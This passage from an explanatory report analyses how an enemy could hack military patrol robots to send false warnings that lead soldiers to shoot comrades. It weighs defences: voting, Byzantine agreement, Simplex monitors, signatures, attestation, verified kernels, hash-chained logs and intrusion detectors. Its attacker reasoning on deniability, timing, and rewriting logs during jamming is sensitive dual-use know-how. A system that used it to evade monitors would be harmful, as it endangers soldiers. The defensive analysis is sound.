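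All these cases involve aircraft, where crews shoot at symbols or distant shapes. The patrol scenario is more like the ground fighting in Gaza, but much less is public about that fighting. In May 2024, Israeli tank fire killed five paratroopers and injured seven other soldiers in Jabalia (Morley, 2024, *Israeli ‘friendly fire’ kills five soldiers in Gaza, IDF confirm*). Ynetnews reported that, earlier in the ground operation, Israeli troops had killed 13 of their own after mistaking them for enemy fighters, although almost every soldier in the field carried a technological marker. Markers may have prevented many other deaths, but they don't prevent all of them, even when no enemy tampers with the markers.

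### How often armies kill their own soldiers

Friendly fire is usually measured as a share of a force's deaths. In the 1991 Gulf War it caused 35 of 148 US combat deaths, or 24%, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993). In Iraq in March and April 2003 it caused about 11% of 115 American battle deaths, by a preliminary count in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Better “Blue Force” Tracking*. In Gaza, Israel National News reported 31 friendly-fire deaths among 451 Israeli soldiers killed, or 7%. MPR News (2024) reported 36 of 188, or 19%, for the early months of that war, but that count includes accidents such as soldiers run over by their own vehicles.

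Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Friendly Fire* cites a 1982 Army study of 269 incidents, which put friendly fire at under 2% of battle casualties in earlier wars. The comparable figure for the 1991 Gulf War, including both dead and wounded, was 17%. Part of the difference is that Iraqi forces killed so few Americans that 35 friendly-fire deaths made up almost a quarter of American battle deaths.

None of these percentages can replace an invented value in the event tree, because they give friendly-fire deaths as a share of all deaths, while the tree requires the share of mistaken identifications that end in a death. Nobody counts the times when a soldier aimed at a comrade and then lowered his rifle. The percentages do show that friendly fire is common enough for one more case to look like an ordinary accident.

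In earlier twentieth-century wars, air strikes and artillery caused almost 75% of friendly-fire incidents, according to CALL. A soldier who believes a false warning might call for mortar fire instead of using his rifle. That takes longer and involves more people, any of whom might notice that the target is too close to the platoon. If nobody does, the mortar fire could kill several soldiers.

### Did armed robots aim at American troops in Iraq?

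None of these cases involved a ground robot, but there is a popular story about one of the three SWORDS robots, small tracked vehicles with machine guns, that the US Army sent to Iraq in 2007. The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008) reported that the robot had swung round and apparently tried to aim at the soldiers accompanying it. The story came from a remark by Kevin Fahey, an Army programme manager, that "the gun started moving when it was not intended to move".

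Fahey and the maker, Foster-Miller, soon corrected it. Danger Room's *Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded (Updated)* (2008) quotes Fahey's statement that SWORDS was still deployed. Foster-Miller acknowledged that the robot had moved without a command three times, all before its safety certification in 2006. A loose wire caused one movement and a broken solder joint caused another. In the third, a motor overheated during a test on a steep slope and the robot slid back down. By the company's account, none of these happened in Iraq, and none involved a gun selecting a person as a target.

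A maker has an obvious interest in such an account, and the Army's caution suggests that the worry was real. Magnuson reported in *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight* that the robots in Iraq stayed behind sandbags because senior leaders had safety concerns. *Gun-toting robots* lists "involuntary movements" among the reasons. In *Pandora's Box*, Shay (2010) quotes an Army project official as saying that the robots had done surveillance and guard duty, that some technical issues remained, and that nobody had used their guns in combat. No one has produced evidence that a SWORDS robot aimed at friendly troops in Iraq, and no account mentions a hack.

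The case is more useful as evidence about trust. A few faults helped keep the first armed robots out of the role their inventors had planned, even though no injuries were reported. Fahey warned that after a really bad incident, it could be 10 or 20 years before anyone tried again. An enemy who feared these robots could also conclude that such an incident might keep them out of use for years.

### What else an enemy could do with the robot

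An enemy who controls a robot has options besides sending false warnings, and most of them look more useful to him. He could watch its video to learn where the platoon is. Just before an ambush, he could shut it down or hide real enemies from its display. If he could also control its gun, he could fire it himself without having to trick a soldier into shooting.

The enemy's strongest alternative to a false warning is using the robot to track the platoon. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that passing the platoon's position to a mortar crew gives a 20% chance of killing two soldiers. That is 0.4 expected deaths, more than four times the 0.09 from a well-timed false warning. Tracking also leaves fewer signs, so the enemy can do it again the next day. A false warning may lead someone to inspect the robot, and the enemy could then lose access that took months to get.

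If the enemy seizes the robot's gun and fires on its own platoon, soldiers will suspect the robot within seconds and switch it off or destroy it. When a false warning leads a soldier to shoot a comrade, investigators will probably begin with the soldier, and they may blame the warning on a software error. The enemy could then use the same flaw against other robots. This depends on how well he has hidden the intrusion, because a warning that appears on the tablet but not in the robot's log would be hard to explain as an accident.

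An enemy might also want soldiers to distrust their robots, since a platoon that thinks its robot got a man killed may refuse to work with it. This aim conflicts with deniability. Soldiers will keep trusting the robots if everyone blames the soldier who fired, but engineers will look for the flaw if people suspect a hack. The enemy partly achieves both aims if soldiers blame a malfunction that nobody can reproduce. He could also stay silent at first and claim the killing later, when he no longer needs the access. The men on Iranian television waited more than three months to make their claim, which may not have been true.

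False warnings make most sense for an enemy who has run out of better options. The robot may have no gun, or its gun may have a separate lock that he can't open. He may already know where the platoon is from his own drones, so tracking it through the robot gains him little. And if he has been watching for weeks and expects a software update to shut him out tomorrow, he loses almost nothing by sending a false warning tonight. Most attackers would probably use the robot to spy first, which makes the patrol scenario rarer than a simple count of hacked robots would suggest. This doesn't change the odds in the event tree, which starts only when an attacker decides to send the warning.

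## What reliability engineering can and cannot do against an attacker

Makers of aircraft and nuclear reactors have long needed equipment that almost never gives a false reading. They install duplicate parts and accept the majority reading, add simple backups, and search methodically for weak points. An army could apply these methods to its robots' warnings, but most of the methods are designed for faults that happen by chance.

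### Why a tested false-alarm rate doesn't hold under attack

Reliability is the probability that a system works correctly for a stated time under stated conditions, whereas security is resistance to an opponent who chooses the conditions. Leveson (2020), who studies accidents in complex systems, argues that neither safety nor security is the same as reliability.

Suppose testers show a robot 10,000 harmless people in the light, weather and terrain it is likely to meet, and it labels 100 of them hostile. Its false-alarm rate is 1%, and the testers can expect about the same rate for other harmless people in the same mix of conditions. An enemy who hasn't hacked the robot can look for the conditions that caused the 100 errors and recreate them, which might raise the rate to nearly 100%. An enemy who has hacked it has changed the machine that the testers measured, and can make it raise false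 alarms whenever he likes. The tests therefore don't establish the robot's false-alarm rate under attack, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't either.

Security testers can determine only whether one team of attackers managed to produce a false warning in the time they had. A more patient team might succeed where they failed.

Very low failure rates are hard to prove even without an enemy. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that statistical testing can't establish such rates for life-critical software. To be 95% confident that a program fails less than once in a million hours, testers would have to run it for about three million hours without a failure, which would take more than 340 years on one robot. Cools and Maathuis (2024), in *Trust or Bust*, reviewed 45 studies of autonomous weapons and concluded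 that nobody can fully assure the weapons' reliability in operations. They add that software is often insecure because the people who specify it leave out security requirements.

### A fault tree for the false warning

Unlike an event tree, a fault tree works backward from the outcome, called the top event, to its possible causes. Gates show how the causes combine. At an OR gate, any one cause is enough, and at an AND gate, all of them must occur.

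Take a robot that reports a person only if its camera and its lidar both detect one. A soldier receives a false hostile warning if any of these things happens:

- An attacker controls the soldier's tablet and draws a symbol on it.
- An attacker transmits a forged message, AND the tablet doesn't check who sent it.
- The robot itself sends a false warning, for any of these reasons:
  - An attacker controls the tracking program and changes a correct label or position.
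  - The record of a friend's position is missing, AND the friend has a visible weapon.
  - The camera gives a false reading, AND the lidar gives a matching one.

A cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any event would make it insufficient, as *Formal Dependability Modeling and Analysis* (2016) explains. This tree has five minimal cut sets. Control of the tablet and control of the tracking program each form a cut set alone, so each is a single point of failure. Requiring a third sensor to agree would make the last cut set harder to achieve but would not affect the other four.

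An AND gate protects the soldier only if both events are unlikely. A comrade on patrol nearly always has a visible weapon, so the missing record is nearly a single point of failure. A forged message can also cause the failure by itself if the maker never built in a check on the sender.

The two sensors can also fail together. If the camera and lidar send their data through one computer, an attacker who controls that computer can falsify both. *A Redundancy-Guided Approach for the Hazard Analysis of Digital Instrumentation and Control* (2020), which deals with nuclear plants, counts a common-cause failure as a single point of failure if it alone can cause the top event.

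Nuclear engineers have also analysed a system that, like the robot in the patrol scenario, is dangerous mainly because someone believes it. *Systems-theoretic Hazard Analysis of Digital Human-System Interface Relevant to Reactor Trip* (Chen, Dinh and colleagues, 2022) examines a display that shows operators whether a reactor core has enough cooling. The team looked for "unsafe information flows", in which one component passes false data to another that relies on it. Assuming that the display's two physically separate halves have the same design, they found 43 software failures that could each lead the operator to the wrong decision.

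That number isn't a count of flaws in a real reactor. Chen and colleagues pieced the design together from public documents and assumed that operators always believe what they see. They also left out the plant's other displays, including an entirely analog one that a software flaw can't affect. But the number still illustrates how little a second copy protects against a design mistake.

### Adding attacks to the tree

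Engineers can add attacks to a fault tree by listing, under each fault, the steps an attacker would take to cause it. Pekaric, Groner and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems*, built software that automates much of this and tried it on a small drone running ROS 2. From a public database of about 272,400 known flaws, the software matched 77 to parts of the drone that mattered for the hazards, though some of the matches may be wrong. The resulting tree for an injury to a person had 1,845 nodes. The process took about 15 minutes, so an army could repeat it whenever somebody published a new flaw.

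The drone's tree omits unpublished flaws unless an expert adds them by hand, and a capable enemy would prefer those flaws. Its probabilities are also doubtful, because the software estimates the chance that anyone will exploit a given flaw, which is a poor guide to what one particular enemy will do to one platoon. Pekaric and colleagues recommend using the results only to compare designs. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (2024) objects to combining safety and security in a single measure, because the two often use different measures.

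### What voting adds

Suppose a robot has three channels, each with its own sensor and software, and sends a warning only if at least two of them label a person hostile. Each channel wrongly labels a harmless person with probability *p* = 0.01. If their errors are independent, the probability that the vote fails is:

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 0.000297 + 0.000001 = 0.000298

The first term is the chance that exactly two channels are wrong, and the second is the chance that all three are. The vote reduces false warnings from one in 100 to about one in 3,400.

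Now suppose that all three channels run the same operating system, and that an attacker exploits a flaw in it with probability 0.005. He then controls all three votes:

0.005 + 0.995 × 0.000298 ≈ 0.0053

This is about 18 times the earlier figure, and the shared flaw accounts for 94% of it. Extra channels would hardly help. With five channels and a majority of three, independent errors would defeat the vote about once in 100,000 times, but the total would fall only from 0.0053 to 0.0050.

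Voting is still worthwhile here, since a single channel with the same flaw would fail with a probability of about 0.015. However, the 0.005 is a guess about an enemy, and the true probability could be close to 1 the day after he finds the flaw. The program that counts the votes is also a single point of failure, because whoever controls it can ignore all three channels.

Safety standards often require engineers to look for common-cause failures. *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (2015) gives the example of an aircraft engine that bursts and damages several components with its debris. In a robot, the common cause could be a fault in a shared battery, a shared software library or the pictures used to train all three detection models.

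### Different designs with the same mistakes

Engineers try to avoid shared flaws by giving each channel a different design. Identical hardware parts can wear out independently, but design faults in software don't necessarily cause independent failures, as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out. In N-version programming, separate teams independently write versions of the same program, and the system chooses its output by a vote among the versions.

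The best-known test of this method, from 1986, used a task much like a threat warning. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two universities each write a program that judged from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. In a million tests, six of the programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But in 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently, that would have happened in only about 126 tests, judging by the statistics Knight and Leveson published. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

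The students had independently made similar mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which isn't always true when a computer rounds numbers. About half of the faults involved more than one program.

Voting would still have helped a great deal. Based on the published counts, a majority vote among three of these programs, chosen at random, would have failed in about 37 tests per million, while an average program alone failed in about 700. If the programs' errors had been independent, the vote would have failed in about one test per million.

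The programs were short, at most 1,004 lines each, and Knight and Leveson warned that other software might behave differently. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and the pair replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had described it inaccurately. Knight and Leveson claimed only that the method may be less reliable than theory predicts, not that it was useless.

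Different designs also make an attacker work harder, because a flaw in one channel may not exist in the others. But the attacker has to control only two of the three channels, and can search for anything they share, such as ROS. Language models have made extra versions much cheaper to write, and people have started experimenting with them, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). If the same model writes every version, though, the versions may well share its mistakes.

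### Robots that tell different stories

A compromised robot can also send "hostile" to one teammate and "clear" to another. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease worked out how many members a group needs to cope with this kind of Byzantine fault. They required that all honest receivers settle on the same message and that, if the sender is honest, they settle on the message it sent.

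Three robots can't meet these conditions if one of them may lie. Suppose robot A sends a report to B and C, which then compare what they received. B received "hostile", but C tells B that A said "clear". Either C is lying about what A said, or A told them different things, and B can't tell which. B has to accept "hostile" in case A is honest. By the same reasoning, if A sent "clear" to C, C has to accept "clear". B and C then disagree, even though both are honest.

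Adding a fourth robot, D, solves the problem. B, C and D tell each other what A reported to them, and each accepts the majority of its three reports. If A is honest and D lies about what A said, B and C still have two correct reports each. If A lies by sending "hostile" to B but "clear" to C and D, all three have the same set of reports and accept "clear".

In general, a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* liars. Suppose a method worked with only 3*f* members. Divide them into three blocs of *f* and treat each bloc as a single robot. All the liars might be in one bloc, so the method would also work for three robots with one liar, which is impossible. A group therefore needs four members to tolerate one liar and seven to tolerate two.

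A platoon with two or three robots has too few for this method. It could count the soldiers' tablets and the command post as members, but it can't safely assume that only one member will send false messages. An enemy who can hack one robot can probably hack every robot of the same model. The method also requires messages between members that haven't been hacked to arrive, and jamming can stop them.

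Digital signatures reduce the number of members needed to tolerate one liar to three, provided nobody can forge them. B and C can then show each other the signed reports they received from A, and two contradictory reports prove that A is lying.

Neither method checks whether a report is true. Lamport and colleagues note that their solution can only guarantee that everyone uses the same input. That may be enough to prevent some dangerous movements, since robots that agree on which crosses a bridge first won't collide there. It can also expose a robot that warns one soldier and tells the command post that all is clear. But if the robot sends everyone the same false warning, the whole platoon will agree on it.

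### A simple monitor for a complex robot

Engineers can protect people from a robot's movements without making all of its software trustworthy. The Simplex architecture, as explained in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), combines a capable but untrusted controller, a simpler safe controller, and a monitor that switches control between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this architecture for machines with learned components, because neither testing nor mathematical verification can rule out behavior their designers did not anticipate.

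Suppose a robot drives at 2 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. It needs 1 metre to stop, plus 0.2 metres if the monitor takes a tenth of a second to react. The monitor therefore brakes whenever a person is within 1.2 metres of the robot's front. This rule doesn't depend on why the main software is driving at a soldier, so it works equally well against a bug and an attacker. But the monitor needs its own distance sensor and control of the brakes, on hardware that an attacker who controls the main software can't reach.

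*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) applies Simplex to mobile robots that follow a path. Its monitor works out from the current situation whether a safe controller could still recover, and it can choose among several safe controllers. The system stayed safe under injected faults, and the monitor's decisions took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at most. That is fast enough for a patrol robot, but an enemy who has studied the monitor is harder to handle than an injected fault.

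Simplex is much weaker against a false warning. To overrule the label "hostile", the monitor would have to determine which side a man is on, and a program simple enough to verify can't do that. There is also no safe fallback equivalent to braking, because blocking a true warning can get soldiers killed.

A monitor could still enforce a few narrow rules. For example, it could change "hostile" to "unidentified person" whenever the marked spot is within 30 metres of a soldier's last known position. This would help the man at the gate, as long as the monitor kept its own record of his position and the attacker couldn't delete it. However, the rule would also make warnings about real enemies at close range vaguer, and an attacker who controlled the tablet could bypass a monitor on the robot.

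*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the idea to perception instead of steering, with machine-learning software and simpler safety software working together. On a patrol robot, a simple program might check whether anything solid is standing where the robot has marked an enemy. If its sensor could be trusted, the program could expose an invented enemy on open ground, but not a comrade relabelled as hostile, because there is a person at that spot.

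### Starting from the death instead of the hacker

Some accidents happen although every part works as designed. The Patriot computer that misidentified the Tornado applied its criteria correctly, but they were too broad. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such dangers. *Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) extended it to deliberate attacks as STPA-Sec, which focuses less on who might attack and more on what makes the system vulnerable.

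For the patrol scenario, analysts would start with the loss they want to prevent, a soldier killed by his own side. They would then diagram who directs whom and what information each person or machine receives. The platoon leader directs the soldiers, and each soldier decides when to fire, partly based on the robot's warnings. Next, the analysts would ask whether each action could be dangerous if someone takes it wrongly, fails to take it, takes it at the wrong time, or stops too soon or too late. Firing at a comrade is one of the wrong actions. Finally, they would list how this could happen, including ways an enemy might arrange.

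The soldier would fire because he believed the figure was hostile, whether that belief came from a dirty lens, a decoy or a hacked tracking program. The analysts might therefore propose a rule that covers all three, such as forbidding anyone to treat a person as hostile on the robot's label alone. They might also notice that nobody tells the robot's partner when a comrade walks round the hedge, and a better sensor wouldn't fix that. A machine can often enforce a rule about dangerous movement, but rules about believing a warning depend mostly on people following them under fire.

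STPA-Sec doesn't calculate how likely an attack is. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) lists earlier uses on a small reconnaissance drone and on self-driving mining equipment, and warns that analysts using it may overlook problems that don't seem related to safety, such as leaks of confidential information. Missing a leak could be serious on patrol, because an enemy can use leaked video to aim and time a false warning.

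## Keeping attackers out and limiting what they can change

Extra sensors help little once an attacker controls something the sensors share. Safety therefore depends largely on how hard it is to gain that control and how much of the robot it covers. Security engineers assume some attackers will get in, so they build defenses in layers.

### The radio link and the signed warning

The first defense against a nearby attacker is to encrypt and authenticate the radio link, which should stop him from watching the robot's video or posing as its operator. In a test for *Practical Zero-Trust for Mission-Critical Robotic Fleets* (2026), an attacker on the robot's network intercepted unencrypted commands and replaced the speeds in them. A monitor detected the interception within seconds in all ten trials. If the commands had been authenticated, the robot would have rejected the forged speeds even without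 the monitor.

Neither protection keeps the link working. In another of the tests, the attacker flooded the system with connection requests, and the robot kept stopping because its commands arrived late. Encryption also leaves the size and timing of messages visible. *Can You Still See Me?* (2022) studies reconstructing a robot's actions from its encrypted traffic. During a patrol, an enemy might notice that the robot transmits a burst of data whenever it detects somebody.

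A robot can also sign its warnings. A chip inside it holds a private key, a secret number that never leaves the chip, and the soldier's tablet holds the matching public key. The robot condenses a message such as "hostile, map reference, 19:42" into a short fingerprint called a hash, and the chip uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. The tablet uses the public key to check that the signature fits the message. If an attacker on the radio link changes "friendly" to "hostile", the check fails, because he can't make a new signature without the private key. He could still replay a genuine warning an hour later, so the signed message must include a time or a serial number.

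An attacker who controls the robot's tracking program can make it label a comrade at the gate as hostile. The robot passes the warning to the chip, as it does with every warning, and the chip signs it. The tablet's check succeeds, because a signature proves only that the message came from that robot and that nobody changed it on the way. The chip cannot check who is at the gate, so a compromised robot can sign a false warning as easily as a true one. If the tablet marks signed warnings with a green tick, soldiers may think the tick means that somebody has confirmed the enemy.

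### Permissions inside the robot

An attacker who gets past the link, or plugs into an open port, reaches the robot's internal network. If the builder has turned on ROS 2's security features, each program has its own certificate and a signed list of what it may publish and read. The camera program, for example, may publish images but not tracks. An intruder then needs more than network access to publish a false track.

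The tracking program still needs permission to publish tracks, so an attacker who takes it over can publish false ones. Developers may also grant overly broad permissions, because these cause no visible trouble, while a missing permission can stop part of the robot from working. An attacker with full control of a computer can also usually read the keys of every program on it. Permissions therefore work best when the programs run on separate computers, or behind strong partitions on the same computer.

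Robots that run the original ROS have no such lists, and official support for its last version ended in May 2025.

### Start-up, updates and attestation

Verified start-up, or secure boot, is meant to stop an enemy from capturing a robot overnight, installing altered software and leaving it for the platoon to find and use. The robot's first instructions are in memory that nobody can rewrite. They check the maker's signature on the next program before running it, that program checks the one after it, and so on up to the detection software. The robot checks updates in the same way. An attacker who alters programs over the radio also loses those changes when the robot restarts, though he may be able to break in again.

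Secure boot accepts anything the maker has signed, including an insider's altered code or a backdoored detection model. It also can't find flaws in genuine software. An enemy might install an old, signed version that has a flaw he knows about. To prevent this, the robot has to keep a version counter and refuse any software with a lower version number.

Attestation lets another device check which programs a robot loaded at start-up. Before a patrol, the checking device sends the robot a random number. The robot's security chip signs the number together with hashes of the loaded programs, and the checking device compares the hashes with a list of approved software. Because the number is new each time, a hacked robot can't reuse an answer from before the hack.

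The hashes describe the programs as they were when they loaded. If the robot starts at six and an attacker takes over the running tracking program at noon, the six o'clock hashes are still correct. Some systems repeat the measurement during operation, but much of the important data on patrol, such as the record of where friendly soldiers are, changes constantly, so there is no approved value to compare it with. The tablet that does the checking must be trustworthy too, because an attacker who controls it can make it display a pass. The security chip can also have flaws, as the recent flaw in Caliptra showed.

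### The helicopter that hackers could not take over

The next barrier is isolation, which stops an attacker who has broken into one part of a machine from reaching the rest. The best-known demonstration is HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a DARPA programme of the 2010s. It relied on formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program meets an exact description of what it should do. Its vehicles used seL4, a verified microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls what memory each program can use and which programs can communicate with each other.

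According to DARPA (2025), a red team, hackers working for the defenders, could take over the vehicles remotely at the start of the programme. The red team had the design documents and the source code, which a real enemy might lack. Fisher, the programme's founding manager, describes the redesign of a vehicle's mission computer in *Formal Methods at Scale*. In the new design, one partition handled communication with the ground station and the flight-control computer, and the other ran the camera software on ordinary Linux. The red team put its own code in the Linux partition, as if it had already broken in.

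At the end of the programme, the red team attacked Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly without a crew, while it was in flight with two test pilots aboard. The attack failed, and the pilots said they couldn't tell the verified software from the ordinary version. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a flight from a Boeing site in Arizona in February 2017 in which the safety pilot never touched the controls. According to DARPA, nobody has hacked the system since, although it is hard to know how many people have tried.

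The attackers had some success. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) reports that Little Bird's weak point was a USB port for storing flight data, and that the red team wrote a virus to enter through it. Hackers could also disrupt a camera through its unprotected Wi-Fi, but they couldn't reach the flight controls or the encryption. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* describes a later demonstration in which hackers entered a conventional quadcopter through its camera, overwrote the keys that protected its command link and flew it to their own base. The verified quadcopter resisted the hackers.

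This is excellent protection against a hijacked aircraft, but it fits the patrol scenario less well because the camera's output can do harm by itself. HACMS stopped a hacked camera from steering the vehicle. On patrol, an attacker confined to the camera partition couldn't drive the robot or fire its gun, but he could still feed false pictures to the detection software, and the robot would send the resulting warning over a secure link. Little Bird had a version of this problem, because its camera can lock onto a spot on the ground and guide the aircraft around it.

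Isolating a robot's components can still limit how an attacker deceives soldiers. Suppose a robot's designers put sensing, messaging and the gun in three separate partitions, and give the camera its own signing key. An attacker in the messaging partition could suppress a warning or invent one, but couldn't produce a signed picture to support it. An attacker in the sensing partition could falsify the picture but couldn't fire the gun, as long as the gun takes no orders from the detection software. An army that wants its robots to aim automatically would have to give up part of that protection.

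### What a proof covers and assumes

A proof establishes a precisely stated property under stated assumptions. The central proof about seL4 shows that its code does what its specification describes, and further proofs show that it keeps correctly configured partitions apart. These proofs assume that the processor works as documented and that the start-up code is correct. They also don't show whether the designers divided the system into sensible partitions. If the design gives the camera software access to the record of friendly positions, an attacker who controls that software can read the record while every proven property still holds.

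*UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) points out that HACMS did not consider how apparently harmless commands can make a drone fail. One property Fisher lists is that the vehicle acts on any authenticated message it receives. This is desirable when the operator sends the messages, but it also means the vehicle would act on commands from an enemy who has captured the operator's controller.

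Nobody can formally prove that a detection model recognises enemies, because nobody can write an exact description of how a hostile person looks in an image. The work involved also limits what can be proved. The original proof of seL4 took about 20 person-years for roughly 8,700 lines of code, and the Linux kernel that many robots run has tens of millions of lines.

DARPA's successor programme, PROVERS, tries to reduce that effort. Collins Aerospace (2024), one of its contractors, says the aim is tools that ordinary defence programmers can use in their normal work and that let them maintain the software step by step. As a first result, Collins Aerospace (2025) reports that its team ran existing software for coordinating several drones, unmodified, inside a sealed virtual machine on seL4. The drones completed a surveillance mission in a simulation that included real hardware.

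This may matter more to armies than the helicopter did, because they own a lot of software that nobody will ever rewrite. But the demonstration showed that boxed-in software still works, which is an easier test than surviving a red team. The box also doesn't correct mistakes in the software inside it.

### Logs that an attacker can't quietly rewrite

An attacker who has caused a death will want to erase the traces. A hash chain makes this harder. Each log entry contains a hash calculated from the entry and the hash before it:

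*h*ₙ = H(entry *n*, *h*ₙ₋₁)

If someone later changes entry 40, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. An attacker who controls the robot could recalculate the whole chain, so the robot has to send its latest hash regularly to a machine the attacker doesn't control. If it reports to the command post every ten minutes, he can rewrite at most the last ten minutes of entries without leaving evidence. If jamming cuts the link for three hours, he can rewrite all the entries from those three hours undetected.

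The chain preserves whatever the robot recorded, true or false. If an attacker controlled the tracking program when it labelled the man at the gate hostile, the log will contain that false label, unaltered. Investigators can detect the false label only if the log also contains something the attacker couldn't falsify, such as the camera's signed picture. Even then, the log can help protect later patrols but can't prevent the shooting that has already happened.

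### An alarm for intercepted commands

Engineers can also watch for signs of an attack in progress. In *Trusted Operations of a Military Ground Robot* (2023), Santoso and Finn tested a detector on a replica of a US Army robot. The robot ran the original ROS and received commands over Wi-Fi. They recorded it for ten minutes, indoors and outdoors, as it drove, turned and stood still. About five minutes in, an attack replaced the operator's driving commands with unrelated data from another of the robot's programs, and the robot stopped obeying the operator.

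The detector sampled 33 readings, such as battery voltage, motor speed and heading, ten times a second. It turned them into small images, and a neural network classified each image as showing normal operation or an attack. Santoso and Finn trained the network on half of the data and tested it on the rest. They made the detector wait until three decisions in a row agreed, to suppress brief errors.

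In the paper, the network classed 99.2% of time windows correctly. It recognised 100% of the attack windows and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the normal ones, or 3.6% without the three-in-a-row rule. About half of the windows came from each group, so 99.2% is the average of 100% and 98.4%. A press release by UniSA (2023), the University of South Australia, described the algorithm as "99% successful in preventing a malicious attack", but the experiment measured detection and didn't prevent any attacks.

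The result is less impressive than it looks because the network may partly have learned to tell the late part of the recording from the early part. The attack came in the second half, when the battery was lower and the motors had been running for longer, and battery charge and motor temperature are both among the 33 readings. Santoso and Finn don't discuss this possibility, and they report no attack-free recording of the same length, which would have shown whether it was true. The attack would also have been obvious to any operator. An attacker who only changed "friendly" to "hostile" in a threat warning wouldn't alter any of the 33 readings.

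Even an excellent detector gives mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose it detects 99% of attack windows, raises a false alarm in 2% of normal ones, and one window in 1,000 is under attack. By Bayes' rule:

P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.999) = 0.00099 / 0.02097 ≈ 5%

In 100,000 windows, the detector would raise 99 real alarms and 1,998 false ones. At ten windows a second, the operator would get about 12 false alarms a minute and would presumably soon switch the detector off. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

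Santoso and Finn got zero false alarms when they used the three-in-a-row rule with half-second windows. But one ten-minute recording supplies only about 300 normal test windows of that length, so the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, only 9% of alarms would be real. Real attacks tend to last longer than one window, so an alarm that continues for a minute is much better evidence than a single alarm. A false threat warning may be a single message, though, and the soldier will probably have decided whether to fire before the minute is over.

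### Zero trust

The Pentagon's main security policy for its networks is zero trust, which the DoD Inspector General (2025) defines as a model in which no user or device is automatically trusted, inside or outside the network's perimeter. On patrol, a tablet would check which robot sent a warning, whether that robot had recently passed attestation, and whether it was allowed to send warnings to this platoon, even if the warning arrived over the platoon's own radio.

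A law for the 2022 fiscal year required the Pentagon to develop a zero-trust strategy that included weapon systems. Detailed guidance now exists for the neighbouring field of operational technology, meaning computers that control physical equipment. The Pentagon, under its new name, the Department of War, published *Zero Trust for Operational Technology Activities and Outcomes* in November 2025. The document lists 105 activities. According to MeriTalk, 84 are minimum requirements and 21 are for an advanced level.

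ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Federal Partners Release Zero Trust Guide for Operational Technology* describes a joint guide that several US agencies issued in 2026. The guide recommends dividing equipment into zones and controlling the connections between them, which is similar to partitioning the systems inside a robot but on a larger scale.

Slides by Resnick (2025), from the Pentagon's zero-trust office, give 2027 as the target for ordinary IT and a provisional 2030 for operational technology, but list weapon systems as a future area with no date. Bernstein (2026), in *Pentagon turns cybersecurity focus to weapons systems, operational technology*, reported on 3 December that defence leaders were working to secure older hardware, so the work has begun. Experience with ordinary IT suggests it won't finish on a particular day. After a reported data breach of the Air Force's main cloud platform, experts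 described zero trust as a moving target in *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks* (Bernstein, 2026).

Zero trust makes it harder for an intruder to move from one machine to another, which was the worry about the Army's new command network. It does little to stop a robot that passes every check from sending a false warning, because the robot is authorized to send warnings.

### Cryptography that has to last as long as the robot

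Signatures, secure boot and attestation all depend on mathematical problems that an enemy can't solve fast enough to be useful. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased AI models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so fixing software bugs won't remove them. They don't affect the post-quantum standards, which are newer methods the US government chose to withstand future quantum computers. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and both plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

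Whichever algorithms are affected, the practical concern for an army is equipment it can't easily change. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency warned that the signatures on built-in software, and the hardware that checks them, may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase (NSA, 2026).

The start-up chip is the worst place in a robot to have old cryptography. An enemy who breaks the encryption on last month's patrol video mostly learns where the platoon was, but if he can forge the maker's signature, secure boot will accept his software as genuine. Attestation may be worthless too if its signatures use the same mathematics. If an army buys a robot in 2026 and keeps it for 15 years, and its start-up chip recognises only today's signatures, the robot's security depends on nobody breaking those signatures before 2041.

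The NSA advises listing where equipment depends on vulnerable cryptography, replacing hardware where necessary, and leaving enough spare processing power and memory for new algorithms. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms, according to Otto (2026) in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. An executive order also moved the deadline for the whole federal government from 2035 to 2030. The Pentagon had set its own deadlines in June, Graham (2026) reported in *Pentagon's quantum strategy ‘a first step’ in preparing for the future*.

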